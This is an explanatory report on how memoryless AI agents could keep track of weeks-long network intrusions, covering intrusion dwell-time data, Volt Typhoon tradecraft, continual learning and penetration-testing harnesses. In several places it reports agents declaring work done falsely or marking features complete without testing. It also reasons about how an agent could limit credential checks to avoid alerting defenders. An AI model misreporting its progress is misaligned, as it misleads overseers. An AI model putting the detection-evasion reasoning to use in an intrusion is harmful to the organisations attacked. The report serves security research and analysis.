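# How AI agents without persistent memory keep track of intrusions that last weeks

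## What a long intrusion has to remember

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, and intruders often stay for weeks or months. Software agents built on language models can now do parts of that work, but a deployed model does not permanently learn from its work and can process only a limited amount of text at a time. Can files, databases and handoff notes preserve knowledge of an intrusion, and how often does that knowledge get lost or become wrong?

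### Dwell time

Security firms measure an intrusion's length by its dwell time, the number of days from the intruder's entry to detection. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the most widely cited figures. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, puts the global median at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. That is still far below the 146 days that SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives for 2015. Espionage cases had a median of 122 days in 2025, as did cases of North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders plant on network appliances, averaged 393 days.

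About half of Mandiant's cases were discovered within two weeks. Mainly spies and long-term insiders have to remember things for months.

Mandiant's figures cover only the intrusions that somebody found. The date of entry may be uncertain, because many organisations keep logs for 90 days and an intruder may have arrived long before the oldest surviving entry. In ransomware cases, the attackers often determine the end date by announcing themselves to the victim, which they did 44% of the time. The figures are also for human intruders. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so the 122 days show how long a campaign can run, but not whether an AI agent could run one.

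Dwell time also includes the days when an intruder does nothing. An intruder who breaks in during January, looks around once in March and gets caught in May has the same dwell time as one who worked every night in between. The median is 122 days for both espionage groups and North Korean IT workers, but the amount of work they do in that time may differ greatly. An espionage group may be idle for most of it, while a North Korean IT worker presumably logs in on most working days because the job requires it.

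The hacking group Volt Typhoon is a well-documented case of intruders staying in networks for a long time while doing little. The United States and its allies attribute the group to the Chinese state, but China denies involvement. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the advisory *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from four other countries. It reports signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The victims ran communications, energy, transport and water systems, and the US agencies judged with high confidence that the intruders were preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis.

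Once the operators had working accounts, they did very little except learn about the network and, at long intervals, renew their credentials. In one network they probably copied the central database of accounts and passwords from three servers over four years, and in another they copied it twice in nine months. CISA interprets the repeated copying as an effort to keep access to valid accounts.

Accounts differ on how well the campaign succeeded. In The Record's *NSA*, a report from a July 2025 conference, Kristina Walter of that agency says the group "really failed" to persist because the government and private firms found it and taught others to hunt for it. In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* (2026), Robert Lee, head of the industrial-security firm Dragos, says the group was still active and some compromised sites will never be found. Either way,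 some of these intrusions went on for years before anyone noticed.

### What the operators need to know

Operational state is the information needed to continue a campaign. It comes in five kinds, and the Volt Typhoon advisory gives an example of each.

- Access held means the ways in that still work. Volt Typhoon's operators often came back through the victim's own remote-access service with a valid account, so they had to know which account went with which organisation.
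- Credentials are of little use without a note of where they worked. At a water utility one administrator's login opened both the remote connection and a first machine inside. Another login might open a single file server and fail everywhere else.
- The network map covers the machines, what each one does and which of them can reach which. At the same utility the operators moved to four servers over nine months, and one of the four sat next to the systems that control physical equipment.
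- Attempts made include the failures. In one network an operator tried to copy a network administrator's browser history, got an error, and then opened an archive that presumably held the same data. About four months later the group returned to that person's browser, this time for the saved passwords. Somebody had kept a note of the machine, or remembered it, or found it again.
- Plans and commitments are the goal, the next step and any rules that the operators have set themselves. CISA suggests that they may at times have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours, so as not to trigger alerts. A newcomer who has not heard of such a rule can break it on the first evening.

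Part of this state sits in the victim's network. A backdoor, a tunnel or a hijacked account remains in place even if the operators forget about it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that the BRICKSTORM backdoor routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. But a backdoor helps only someone who knows that it exists and how to reach it. Defenders may also remove it at any time, and it doesn't show why an operator put it there.

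Another part sits in the operators' records, which include notes, lists of accounts and stolen documents. Volt Typhoon's operators, for example, took diagrams of industrial equipment from one victim's file server, which they could then study at leisure. The victim's clean-up can't remove these records, but they go out of date. Each time the victim changes a password, one line of a stolen password database becomes a stale entry, a fact that was true when recorded but no longer is. If the operators then write down the new password in one file and leave the old one in another, they have a state inconsistency, which means that the record contradicts itself or the actual network.

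The rest is in an operator's head. Operators often don't write down why an attempt failed, which server seemed to have unusually good monitoring, or which administrator works late. When they forget or leave, the result is state loss, meaning that a fact once known is missing or cannot be found when somebody needs it.

### How human teams pass it on

A handoff is the passing of operational state from one person, agent or run to the next. Incident responders see an intrusion from the victim's side, so public reports cover much of what intruders did but very little of how they briefed one another. Outsiders therefore mostly have to infer how a team of intruders copes with shifts and departures.

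Human operators probably keep track of a long intrusion mostly the way any workplace keeps track of its work. Colleagues can ask each other questions, and a newcomer can sit beside the person who is leaving. Notes can be short and bad as long as somebody who remembers what they mean is still around. When memory and notes both fail, the team can look again. Volt Typhoon's repeated copying of credentials would also serve this purpose, since a fresh copy is as useful to an operator who joined last week as to one who helped make the last copy. CISA adds that the group keeps studying its targets long after the break-in. But each repetition gives the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

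Criminal groups also pass footholds to one another. One group breaks into many networks with low-effort methods, such as malicious advertisements, then sells or gives the access to another group that deploys ransomware. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, these handoffs appeared in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. In ransomware cases, a foothold established by a separate group was the most common way in, at 30%.

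The median time from first access to the handoff to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, by Mandiant's count. This measures only how fast access changes hands, not how well the groups share knowledge. SecurityWeek explains that the short interval can result from automation, in which the group that breaks in delivers the second group's malware directly instead of advertising the access on a criminal forum, as it might once have done. The second group then has its own tools running inside the network and can start whenever it likes. In one case from 2025, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity.

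So the groups have sped up the handoff partly by having less to hand over. They mostly pass on state that sits in the victim's network, and they do it at the very start of the intrusion, when there is hardly any map, list of failures or plan to pass on. A team that took over in the fourth month would need much more.

Something closer to that may happen between groups that work for states. Dragos (2026) describes a group it calls SYLVANITE, which breaks into organisations and hands established footholds to VOLTZITE, a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. Dragos's staff found SYLVANITE while responding to incidents at US electric and water utilities, where it had also extracted credentials that would be useful to a successor. It is unclear from Dragos's announcement whether SYLVANITE hands over notes or maps along with the footholds.

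### What a language model keeps

An AI agent has the same problem, but more severely. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developers adjust during training. The models that companies deploy today are generally fixed-weight models, meaning that their weights do not change while they are in use. Such a model can use what it learned in training, such as how corporate networks tend to look, but its weights contain nothing about the particular network it was exploring yesterday.

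The model has to receive everything specific to the task as text. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The harness is the software that runs the model's tools, feeds the model text and stores its outputs.

The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far. The model produces more text, which may include a request to run a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends the longer text back. The model retains nothing between turns. It appears to remember what it did five minutes ago because the harness sends it the transcript each time.

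A session is one continuous run of an agent, from an initial context to its end or restart. When it ends, the model can no longer see the transcript, and the next session starts with whatever the harness provides, which may be only a page of instructions. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats a passage in which Anthropic compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift. The comparison also fits intrusions, except that human engineers could call the previous shift.

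A bigger context window only postpones the problem, because even a million-token window fills up, as Osmani points out, and a model's performance gets worse well before the limit. He expects a 24-hour run to exceed any window that developers have planned. Harnesses handle this by compacting the history, which means replacing it with a shorter summary so the run can continue, or by having the model write notes to files.

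Saving the whole transcript is also possible, but it may be far longer than the context window, so something still has to select the parts that the model will see. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a complete log of events outside the model, so that a new copy of the harness can fetch the log after a crash and resume from the last event. (Anthropic calls that log the "session", which is a different use of the word.) Compaction and trimming select what to keep in advance, when a failed login from week two may seem irrelevant even though it will matter in week nine. Anthropic concedes that "it is difficult to know which tokens the future turns will need".

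The number of handoffs between sessions depends more on how often the agent is active than on dwell time. An agent running day-long sessions back to back would need 121 handoffs to cover 122 days, while one that ran once a month would need about four. The monthly agent would use no tokens while idle, but each handoff would have to cover a month in which passwords expire and machines disappear.

An agent has two of the places where a human team keeps its knowledge that outlast a session. One is the victim's network, where the backdoors and accounts remain, and the other is any external record, which is operational state stored outside the model in files, a database or a graph. The context window is the closest thing an agent has to an operator's head, but it empties at every restart. If an agent abandons a server because the responses look like a trap, that reason will be available in the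 next session only if it was saved to the external record and the harness or the model retrieves it.

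## Whether written records can replace memory in principle

An agent could keep perfect notes on an intrusion and still be worse at it than a person who had worked on it from the start. How likely this is depends on whether AI systems need to learn on the job, a broader question on which people disagree.

### The case against relying on notes

In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Continual learning means learning that goes on after a system has started work. Patel argued that a model may begin a job with more ability than the average person, but it doesn't improve over the following months as an employee does.

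His analogy is a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone and must now play Charlie Parker. None of the students learns to play, even though the notes improve each time.

Patel also gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which condenses its history into a summary during long sessions. He finds that it then often undoes an improvement that he and the model had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it.

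Patel doesn't discuss hacking, but his argument applies to it. An agent without persistent memory starts each session like a competent newcomer who has read the notes, and on day 100 it has no more practice with the network than on day 1. The defenders get better with practice, so they should gradually gain the advantage in a long intrusion.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the problem, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In December 2025 Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in a comment on the June essay that memory was usually not what limited agents. In mid-2025 they couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a task, which he attributed to poor planning and confusion.

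### The case for long contexts and files

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the opposing view in an interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argues that training already gives a model much broader knowledge than any employee has, and that the model can learn whatever is specific to the job from its context window. He compares this to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and he considers lengthening the window an engineering problem with no scientific obstacle. He thinks training and context together "may just be enough" for extremely capable AI, but he isn't sure, and Anthropic is also working on continual learning.

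Amodei's main evidence is programming, where people who complain about Claude Code seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the codebase is an external memory and most jobs have nothing like it. Amodei took this as support for his view. He argued that if a model can read the code and then do what a new engineer needs six months to learn, the context window has replaced six months of learning. Amodei sells the product he was praising, and much of his evidence comes from his own company, but neither fact affects the logic of his argument.

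The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* goes further and claims that context plus stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Its author is fairly confident of this but admits not having searched the literature thoroughly.

Patel returned to the question in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He objects to fitting the six months that a new employee might need to become useful into the context window, as his opponents might propose, because attention to a long text takes too much computer memory. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, while training stores only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token the model reads, a difference of a factor of 35 million. He also repeats the saxophone point: "I just don't think you can accumulate new skills by passing yourself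 notes."

### Facts and skills

Amodei is most convincing about facts, and Patel about skills. A password or the reason for abandoning a server is a fact that one sentence can record and any competent reader can use. A sentence can also describe how to play the saxophone, but reading it does not give someone the skill.

The operational state of an intrusion consists mostly of facts. Even what human operators keep in their heads, such as which administrator works late, is often a fact that nobody wrote down. Intruders also work largely by typing commands and reading the replies, so their work is more like programming than playing music. Patel himself expects text summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering. The agent learns the general skills of intrusion in training, so it has them from the start.

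Some skills are specific to one victim, such as a feel for what normal activity looks like in that company. An agent can record its observations, but someone who has watched the network for three months will probably judge an odd reply better than someone who has only read about it. Notes also rely on the reader knowing the concepts in them, so a page on an obscure industrial control system may be useless to a model whose training data included nothing similar.

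*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can improve through text alone, with its weights fixed. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was given 109 tasks in four environments, such as bugs in a single code repository and faulty queries to a single database. It solved 28.8% of them without any memory of earlier tasks. With transcripts of its own earlier attempts in its context, it solved 49.4% in the best setup. When its weights were updated through reinforcement learning, it solved 37.0% without transcripts and 51.6% with them.

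Most of the improvement therefore came from text, which supports Amodei's view. But the experiment was easier than an intrusion would be, because every attempt began in a fresh copy of the environment that nobody had changed between attempts, and the model saw whole transcripts instead of summaries.

With transcripts alone, the model looked up less of what it already knew, but it also often skipped checks that the new task required. Adding reinforcement learning, which updates the model's weights, restored much of the checking without bringing back the unnecessary look-ups. The model apparently got its knowledge of the environment from the transcripts and better habits from the training.

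### An intrusion as a decision problem

Decision theory describes more exactly what a record would have to do. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes work that models hacking as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of choices made without full knowledge of the situation. This model suits intrusions because an attacker doesn't know how the network is set up or whether a given attempt will succeed.

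*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) models penetration testing using states, actions and observations. A state is the true configuration of the network, including its machines, its services and the tester's level of access. An action is a scan or an attempt to get in, and an observation is the partial information it returns. The history, h_t, is everything the agent has done and seen up to step t.

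From the history the agent can form a belief state, which *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) defines as

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t).

A belief gives the probability of each state the network might be in, given the whole history. In *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), for example, the attacker's belief covers whether the defender has fixed each vulnerability, how far each machine is compromised and how likely detection is.

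After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b_{t+1}(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b_t(s).

The sum on the right adjusts the old belief for possible changes in the network since the last step. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that would explain the new observation. The update uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, so the agent can discard the rest of the history.

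Statisticians call a summary a sufficient statistic if it keeps everything relevant from the original data. *PABU* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents to keep compact beliefs, applies the term to a belief that, in principle, contains everything in the agent's history that matters for later decisions. A written record can also be sufficient, provided that any two histories that lead to the same record call for the same choices from then on.

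Suppose one login failed because the password was wrong and another because the account was locked. The two failures call for different next steps, but an agent reading the record later can't tell them apart if both are recorded only as "login failed", without the reason.

A record can replace the history in principle, but in practice nobody can write down the full belief state of a real network. If each of 100 machines can be untouched, partly compromised or fully compromised, there are 3^100 combinations, or about 5 × 10^47. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* notes that exact methods quickly become infeasible as networks grow, and that earlier researchers had to treat each target machine as a separate problem. Any usable record is therefore an approximation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that an agent working from a written history with gaps has a coarser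 picture than the true belief state.

Whether the notes are sufficient also depends on the goal. An agent looking for financial data can ignore a machine that controls pumps. If its operators change the goal in week six, it needs notes that it had no reason to take earlier.

The theory also assumes that an agent chooses well once it has the right belief. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) separates belief from choice by defining a strategy as a memory, a rule for updating it and a function that picks the next move from the memory and the current state. In an agent with fixed weights, the memory can grow every day, but the model that picks the next move stays the same. Written advice can still change how that model behaves, which is why *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts updates to an agent's stored state as learning, just like updates to its weights. Patel objects that such advice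 can't replace practice.

Hoy, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Context Management*, tested agents that had to rely entirely on their own written record. After every step the model rewrote its memory, and at the next step it saw only the task, that memory and the newest observation. *ABBEL* (2025) describes a similar loop in which the model acts on a belief written in plain language. On a set of command-line tasks, Hoy and colleagues' method lowered the success rate of most of the four models they tried, but Kimi K3 did as well as it did with its full history. So a short record can be enough for tasks of that length, but most of the models weren't good enough at writing one.

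### Four conditions

For a fact from day 3 to improve a decision on day 40, four things have to go right.

- The agent wrote it down. This includes reasons, which a summary easily drops, as in Patel's example from Claude Code.
- The agent finds it again. A note in a file that nobody opens is as useless as no note, and the agent may not know that there is anything to look for.
- It is still true. The network changes whether or not the agent is watching.
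- The agent trusts it to the right degree. An agent that doubts a good entry repeats work, while one that believes a bad entry acts on it.

Failures of the first two conditions cause state loss. When the third condition fails, the record contains a stale entry, and the fourth determines how much harm that entry does.

The chance that the fact helps is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If each were 0.95, a number chosen only for illustration, the product would be about 0.81, and the agent would still fail to benefit from almost one fact in five.

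Trust is the hardest of the four to arrange, because a plain note doesn't show how sure its writer was. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) has the model store its belief as a list of short claims, each with a stated probability. *LAMB* (2026) keeps confirmed facts apart from open hypotheses, though in a numerical form inside the model. Neither method helps if the agent skips its checks. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the model with transcripts increasingly submitted its database corrections without first running a query. It got more of them right than before, but also submitted more wrong answers.

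### How much text a campaign produces

The inputs to the calculations from here on are invented. They show which assumptions matter and are not estimates of any real campaign.

Suppose an agent works for 20 days, runs 300 commands a day and adds 700 tokens to its history with each command, including the reply and the agent's reasoning. The total is 20 × 300 × 700 = 4.2 million tokens. A window of 1 million tokens would fill up before the end of the fifth day, consistent with Amodei's remark that a million tokens can be days of learning.

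A context window of 10 million tokens would hold this campaign. But at the same pace, the 122 days of a median espionage case would produce about 26 million tokens if the agent worked every day.

The text is easy to store, since 4.2 million tokens at roughly four characters each take up less than 20 megabytes on a disk. But for the model to attend to all of it at once, it would need about 1.3 terabytes of working memory at Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token, though newer designs need less.

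If the harness sets aside 50,000 tokens for the record, it must shrink the history by a factor of 84. Much of that is easy because command output is repetitive and a long scan may contain only two useful lines, but identifying those lines is difficult.

### How facts disappear

If a fact survives each handoff with probability 0.99, independently of the other handoffs, it survives 120 handoffs with probability 0.99^120, or about 0.30. An agent with daily sessions makes about that many handoffs in 122 days. If the agent notices 90% of its losses and repairs them by looking up the facts again before the next handoff, the loss per handoff drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the probability that a fact survives all 120 rises to about 0.89.

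| Handoffs | Facts surviving, no repair | Facts surviving, 90% of losses repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 120 | 30% | 89% |
| 365 | 3% | 69% |

An agent that worked once a month would have only four handoffs and would lose very little this way. For the daily agent to keep 90% of its facts without any repair, the chance of losing any given fact at each handoff could be no more than about 1 in 1,100.

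Many steps depend on several facts, such as an account, its password, a machine where it works, a route to that machine and the reason for going there. If each fact is lost independently of the others, the probability that all five survive 120 handoffs is about 0.2% without repair and 55% with it.

However, losses are unlikely to be independent. A summary that drops one failed attempt as unimportant will probably drop the others too, and deleting a file loses everything in it. In the extreme case, each handoff carries a 1% risk of losing the whole record. The agent still has a 30% chance of keeping any given fact, but because the facts are now lost together, it has a 30% chance of keeping all five and a 70% chance of having nothing left to rebuild from.

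Some facts are also more likely to be lost than others. If half of them were never lost and the other half survived each handoff with probability 0.98, the average would still be 0.99 per handoff, but about 54% would remain after 120 handoffs instead of 30%. The remaining facts would mostly be the kind the summariser always keeps, which may not be the kind the agent needs.

The calculation assumes that every handoff can destroy a fact. That fits an agent that rewrites its old summary each time, but not one that only adds to a file, where old lines stay unless somebody deletes them. With such a file, the risk shifts to the second condition, because the right line gets harder to find as the file grows. Failing to find a line does less lasting damage than deleting it, because the next session may still find it. Measurements from long agent runs outside hacking give a better idea of the actual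 rates than these assumptions can.

Some lost facts are easier to recover than others. An agent that has lost the address of a file server can find the server again if it still has access. It can't look up why it decided against something three weeks ago, because that reason was never in the network. If it forgets that an approach failed, it may find out only by trying the approach again.

### How facts go out of date

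Suppose an agent has recorded 40 working credentials, and half of those still valid stop working every 10 days. After 21 days, the expected number that still work is 40 × 2^(−21/10), or about 9. The file still lists all 40 and doesn't show which ones still work.

The result depends almost completely on the half-life. If each password instead lasted exactly 90 days and the expiry dates were evenly spread, about 31 of the 40 would still work after 21 days. Credentials can also fail all at once, for instance when a company discovers the intrusion and resets every account.

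A belief state would track credentials that stop working better than a plain list, because its update formula allows for change even when the agent observes nothing. With a 10-day half-life, the probability that each credential still works would have fallen to 0.23 by day 21. A list entry that just says "works" doesn't reflect that decline. Adding the date lets a later session discount the entry, provided that the model knows roughly how quickly credentials stop working and actually makes the adjustment.

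Correcting old entries can damage good ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on facts from monthly copies of Wikipedia, some of which had changed. One method left the model's weights alone and kept rewriting its instructions. It did better than the other methods on the changed facts, where its score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.24 over the test. On the unchanged facts, its score fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The paper links this to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to tell which beliefs are out of date when the world changes and which can stay. It tested only one small model, so a stronger one may do better.

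An agent can look again to check whether a single entry is still correct, but during an intrusion this can alert the defenders. Suppose that every failed login has a 2% chance of doing so. Testing all 40 credentials would produce about 31 failures and a 47% chance of at least one alert. Testing them in random order until one works would produce about three failures on average and a risk of around 6%. A cautious agent would therefore accept a largely outdated record and check only what its next step requires. Some checks are much less risky than others, since reading a file on a machine the agent already controls may attract no attention. A programming agent faces hardly any of this risk, because it can reread its codebase as often as it likes.

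The 90% repair rate in the loss calculation also applies only if the agent knows something is missing. It often will, for example when it needs a password and finds none. But a false entry provides an answer, so the agent stops searching. The next session copies the entry into its summary, perhaps without any doubts recorded earlier, and may base further notes on it. If each handoff had a 0.1% chance of turning a true entry into a false one, about 11% of entries would be false after 120 handoffs. The same share of facts would be missing in the loss calculation after repairs, but the agent would have no reason to look for false entries until it acted on them.

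## Ways of storing campaign knowledge outside the model

How quickly an agent loses facts or collects false ones depends on who writes to its external record, when they write, and how much of the record the model sees again. Most published designs for such records come from programming or from penetration testing, in which people attack a computer system with its owner's permission. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, distinguish the context window from short-term stores outside it, such as a trace of what the agent has explored, and from persistent stores, such as a database of findings. A campaign that lasts months needs a persistent store.

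### Transcripts and summaries

The simplest external record is the full transcript. Nobody has to decide in advance what matters, but the transcript of a long campaign soon outgrows the model's context window. Even when a long text fits, models tend to overlook material in the middle, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems for penetration testing.

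Anthropic's managed service keeps a complete log and lets the model fetch parts of it by position. The model can continue from where it last stopped reading, or go back a few events to see what led up to a given moment. This works only if the agent has information that something happened and roughly when.

With compaction, a model usually summarises the history once it reaches a set size, then works from that summary. Peng and colleagues report that PentestGPT-v2 starts summarising less relevant material when the context is 40% full and deletes older parts beyond 70%, while CyberStrikeAI waits until 90%. Some systems cut text without summarising it. AutoPentest keeps only the first and last 3,000 characters of any command output longer than 30,000, so it discards at least 80% of such an output before any model reads it.

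If a summary omits a fact, the harness can recover it only if it saved a copy of the original. ARACNE, another system in the review, overwrites the original file with the summary. EnIGMA instead saves long outputs to a file and gives the model a short notice explaining how to open it. In EnIGMA's tests, an overly simple summariser lowered the success rate by 2.6%. The loss was small, but the tests were single hacking challenges, and a campaign of months would give a summariser far more chances to drop something important.

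### Notes files and the handoff between sessions

With a notes file, the agent decides during the work what to keep. SickHackShark and Tinyctfer instruct the model to make a note as soon as it finds a credential or a vulnerability, so the fact isn't lost if a later summary leaves it out. The next session reads the file, and a person can read it too. The design fails when the agent doesn't write something down, or when the file grows so long that a later session reads only part of it.

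Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, describes this kind of handoff step by step for agents that write software. In the first session, the agent follows separate instructions to create a startup script, a progress file that logs what agents have done, and a first entry in Git, which records changes to the code. It also expands the user's short request into a list of features. For a copy of Claude's website, the list had more than 200 features. Each came with testing steps and was initially marked as not working.

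In each later session, the agent first uses the progress file and the Git history to find out where the project stands. It then makes a limited amount of progress, leaves the code in working order and writes an update for the next session.

Anthropic built this because compaction alone wasn't enough. Opus 4.5, a leading programming model at the time, failed in two ways when it ran in a loop with compaction. It tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened and spent a lot of time getting the application to work again. Later in a project, a new session would see how much already existed and declare the job done. A summary by another writer, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists a third failure, in which agents marked features as complete without testing them from end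 to end.

The half-finished feature is a case of state loss because its plan existed only in the old context window. The other two failures are false beliefs about progress, which a longer notes file wouldn't fix. The feature list helps because each entry comes with a test that a later session can repeat, but an intruder can't retest a list of passwords as freely.

Git also lets an agent restore the last working version when a change breaks something, according to Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness*, a summary on a company's website. An intruder can restore old notes this way, but not the earlier condition of someone else's network. Zapvol also describes the information in such files as "lossless and always available", which is true only of what the agent wrote down.

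Anthropic tested the method only on web applications. VentureBeat reports that it expected some lessons to carry over to scientific research or financial modelling, but had not yet shown whether one general agent or several specialised ones would work better.

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic compared compaction with context resets, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as it approached what it treated as its context limit, even with compaction. Resets solved this problem, but they made each run slower and more expensive, and the new agent depended entirely on the quality of the handoff. Opus 4.5 hardly showed the behaviour, so resets were unnecessary, at least for builds that lasted hours. Anthropic dropped them and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

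The same follow-up divides the work among three agents, a planner, a builder and a tester. Anthropic had found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that it is easier to make a separate tester sceptical than to make a builder self-critical. The tester still needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it found real faults and then approved the work anyway. In one comparison the three agents cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but only they produced a playable game. If agents overrate their own intrusions in the same way, some of the successes in their notes will be false. Anthropic has also described a process called "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

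### PentestGPT's task tree

Researchers in penetration testing ran into the memory problem early. *PentestGPT* (2023) began with a test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, divided into 182 sub-tasks. A human expert typed in whatever the model proposed and reported the results without adding advice. The most common cause of failure was lost session context, which meant that the models no longer took earlier results into account. It was counted 74 times in 195 trials, compared with 55 for wrong commands. The six listed causes add up to 285, so some trials must have had more than one. Context windows were small then, at most 32,000 tokens for GPT-4, and the output of a single tool could take up thousands. The models also tended to pursue the most recent findings and neglect earlier ones.

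One system records progress in a task tree. The target is at the root, its services form the branches, and the lowest entries are single tasks with a status such as completed, failed or to do. One model session maintains the tree as an indented list and chooses the next task. A second session, which starts afresh each time, turns that task into commands, and a third condenses the results. After every update, the system checks that only the lowest entries have changed. If anything else has changed, the model has to redo the update. The check protects the rest of the tree from accidental rewriting, but it doesn't verify that a task marked "failed" really failed.

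With GPT-4, PentestGPT solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, while GPT-4 alone solved four easy machines and one medium one. Neither solved any of the hard machines. When the researchers switched off the part that maintains the tree, the system completed 53.6% as many sub-tasks. That probably overstates the tree's contribution, because the remaining parts filled the context with material that confused the model, which made the reduced system do worse than GPT-4 alone.

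The tree didn't stop PentestGPT from forgetting earlier findings. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) describes a run in which GPT-4o obtained a login for SSH, a remote-access service, but had already forgotten that the target offered SSH, and failed the task. The researchers suspected that it forgot because each part of PentestGPT used only the last five exchanges. They added a running summary of earlier summaries and a task list that marks each task as done, to do or in progress.

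A tree also separates related facts. A password found through the web server may give access to the file server, but the two servers are on different branches, and Peng and colleagues note that systems of this kind have trouble sharing information across branches. PentestGPT-v2 keeps short summaries of its inactive branches and can return to them when it finds new credentials.

By July 2026 the PentestGPT project had a version that works quite differently, which *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested. One model chooses each task and another carries it out, both in a fresh session every time. Neither can write directly to the record, which an ordinary program, the controller, keeps in a database. The controller accepts an observation only if it is an exact passage from real tool output, so a model can't enter a login that never took place, though it can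 still misread the output.

The database keeps everything, but the planning model receives only an extract with the open tasks, four recently closed ones, six recent observations and some related material. An old observation can therefore be in the database but missing from the extract when the planner needs it. To address this, Lovelace and colleagues copied every observation into notes that the planner could consult. Claude Opus 4.8 solved all three practice machines with and without these notes. It never repeated an identical exploration task in either condition, so there was no forgetting for the notes to correct. Runs on the two harder machines averaged about 20 to 27 minutes, which is too short to show much about campaigns that last weeks.

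Keeping notes slowed the older PentestGPT, which the researchers ran with the open model Kimi K2.5. The model had to write the notes itself after each step, and its average reasoning time per step rose from 99 to 287 seconds with no gain in results.

The researchers also tested the new version on a longer target, using Opus 5 and no extra notes. All three runs reached their limit of 60 planning decisions without taking full control of the machine. The planner again repeated no identical task, but it kept dividing the same two parts of the target into smaller and smaller investigations and rarely attempted an attack. This supports Greenblatt's view that poor planning limits agents more often than poor memory does. Forgetting did occur with the older system, however. In one failed run, Kimi K2.5 spent about two-thirds of its time repeating analysis it had already done.

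One of the runs on the longer target also showed that a record has to keep matching the state of the network. The target crashed, and the researchers resumed on a fresh copy. The rollback removed an attack task that the planner had already selected.

### Shared text, failure logs and planning programs

When several agents work on one intrusion, they need a common record. VulnBot divides an attack into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, and keeps a graph of tasks and their dependencies within each phase. Between phases, a summariser condenses the main results into plain text for the next planner. This summary may omit a detail that seemed unimportant during scanning. The fixed order of phases is also a problem, because an intruder who gains new access often needs to go back and explore again.

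VulnBot also saves successful tasks in a vector database, which finds texts by similarity of meaning, and consults similar past tasks when it updates its plan. *PentestGPT* had considered such a database for tool outputs but decided against relying on it, because many outputs differ only in small details and a similarity search easily returns the wrong one. That is a serious weakness in a network with 50 nearly identical office computers, where the agent needs to know which of them accepted a password.

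RefPentester keeps structured logs of failures as well as successes. One of its components scores each result against preset rules and, if the task failed, works out a reason and passes it to the components that choose and write the next step. It can also search the logs so that the system doesn't repeat an error. However, the reason is a model's interpretation and can be wrong. If a login failed because the server was offline but the logged reason is a wrong password, later sessions may give up on a password that works.

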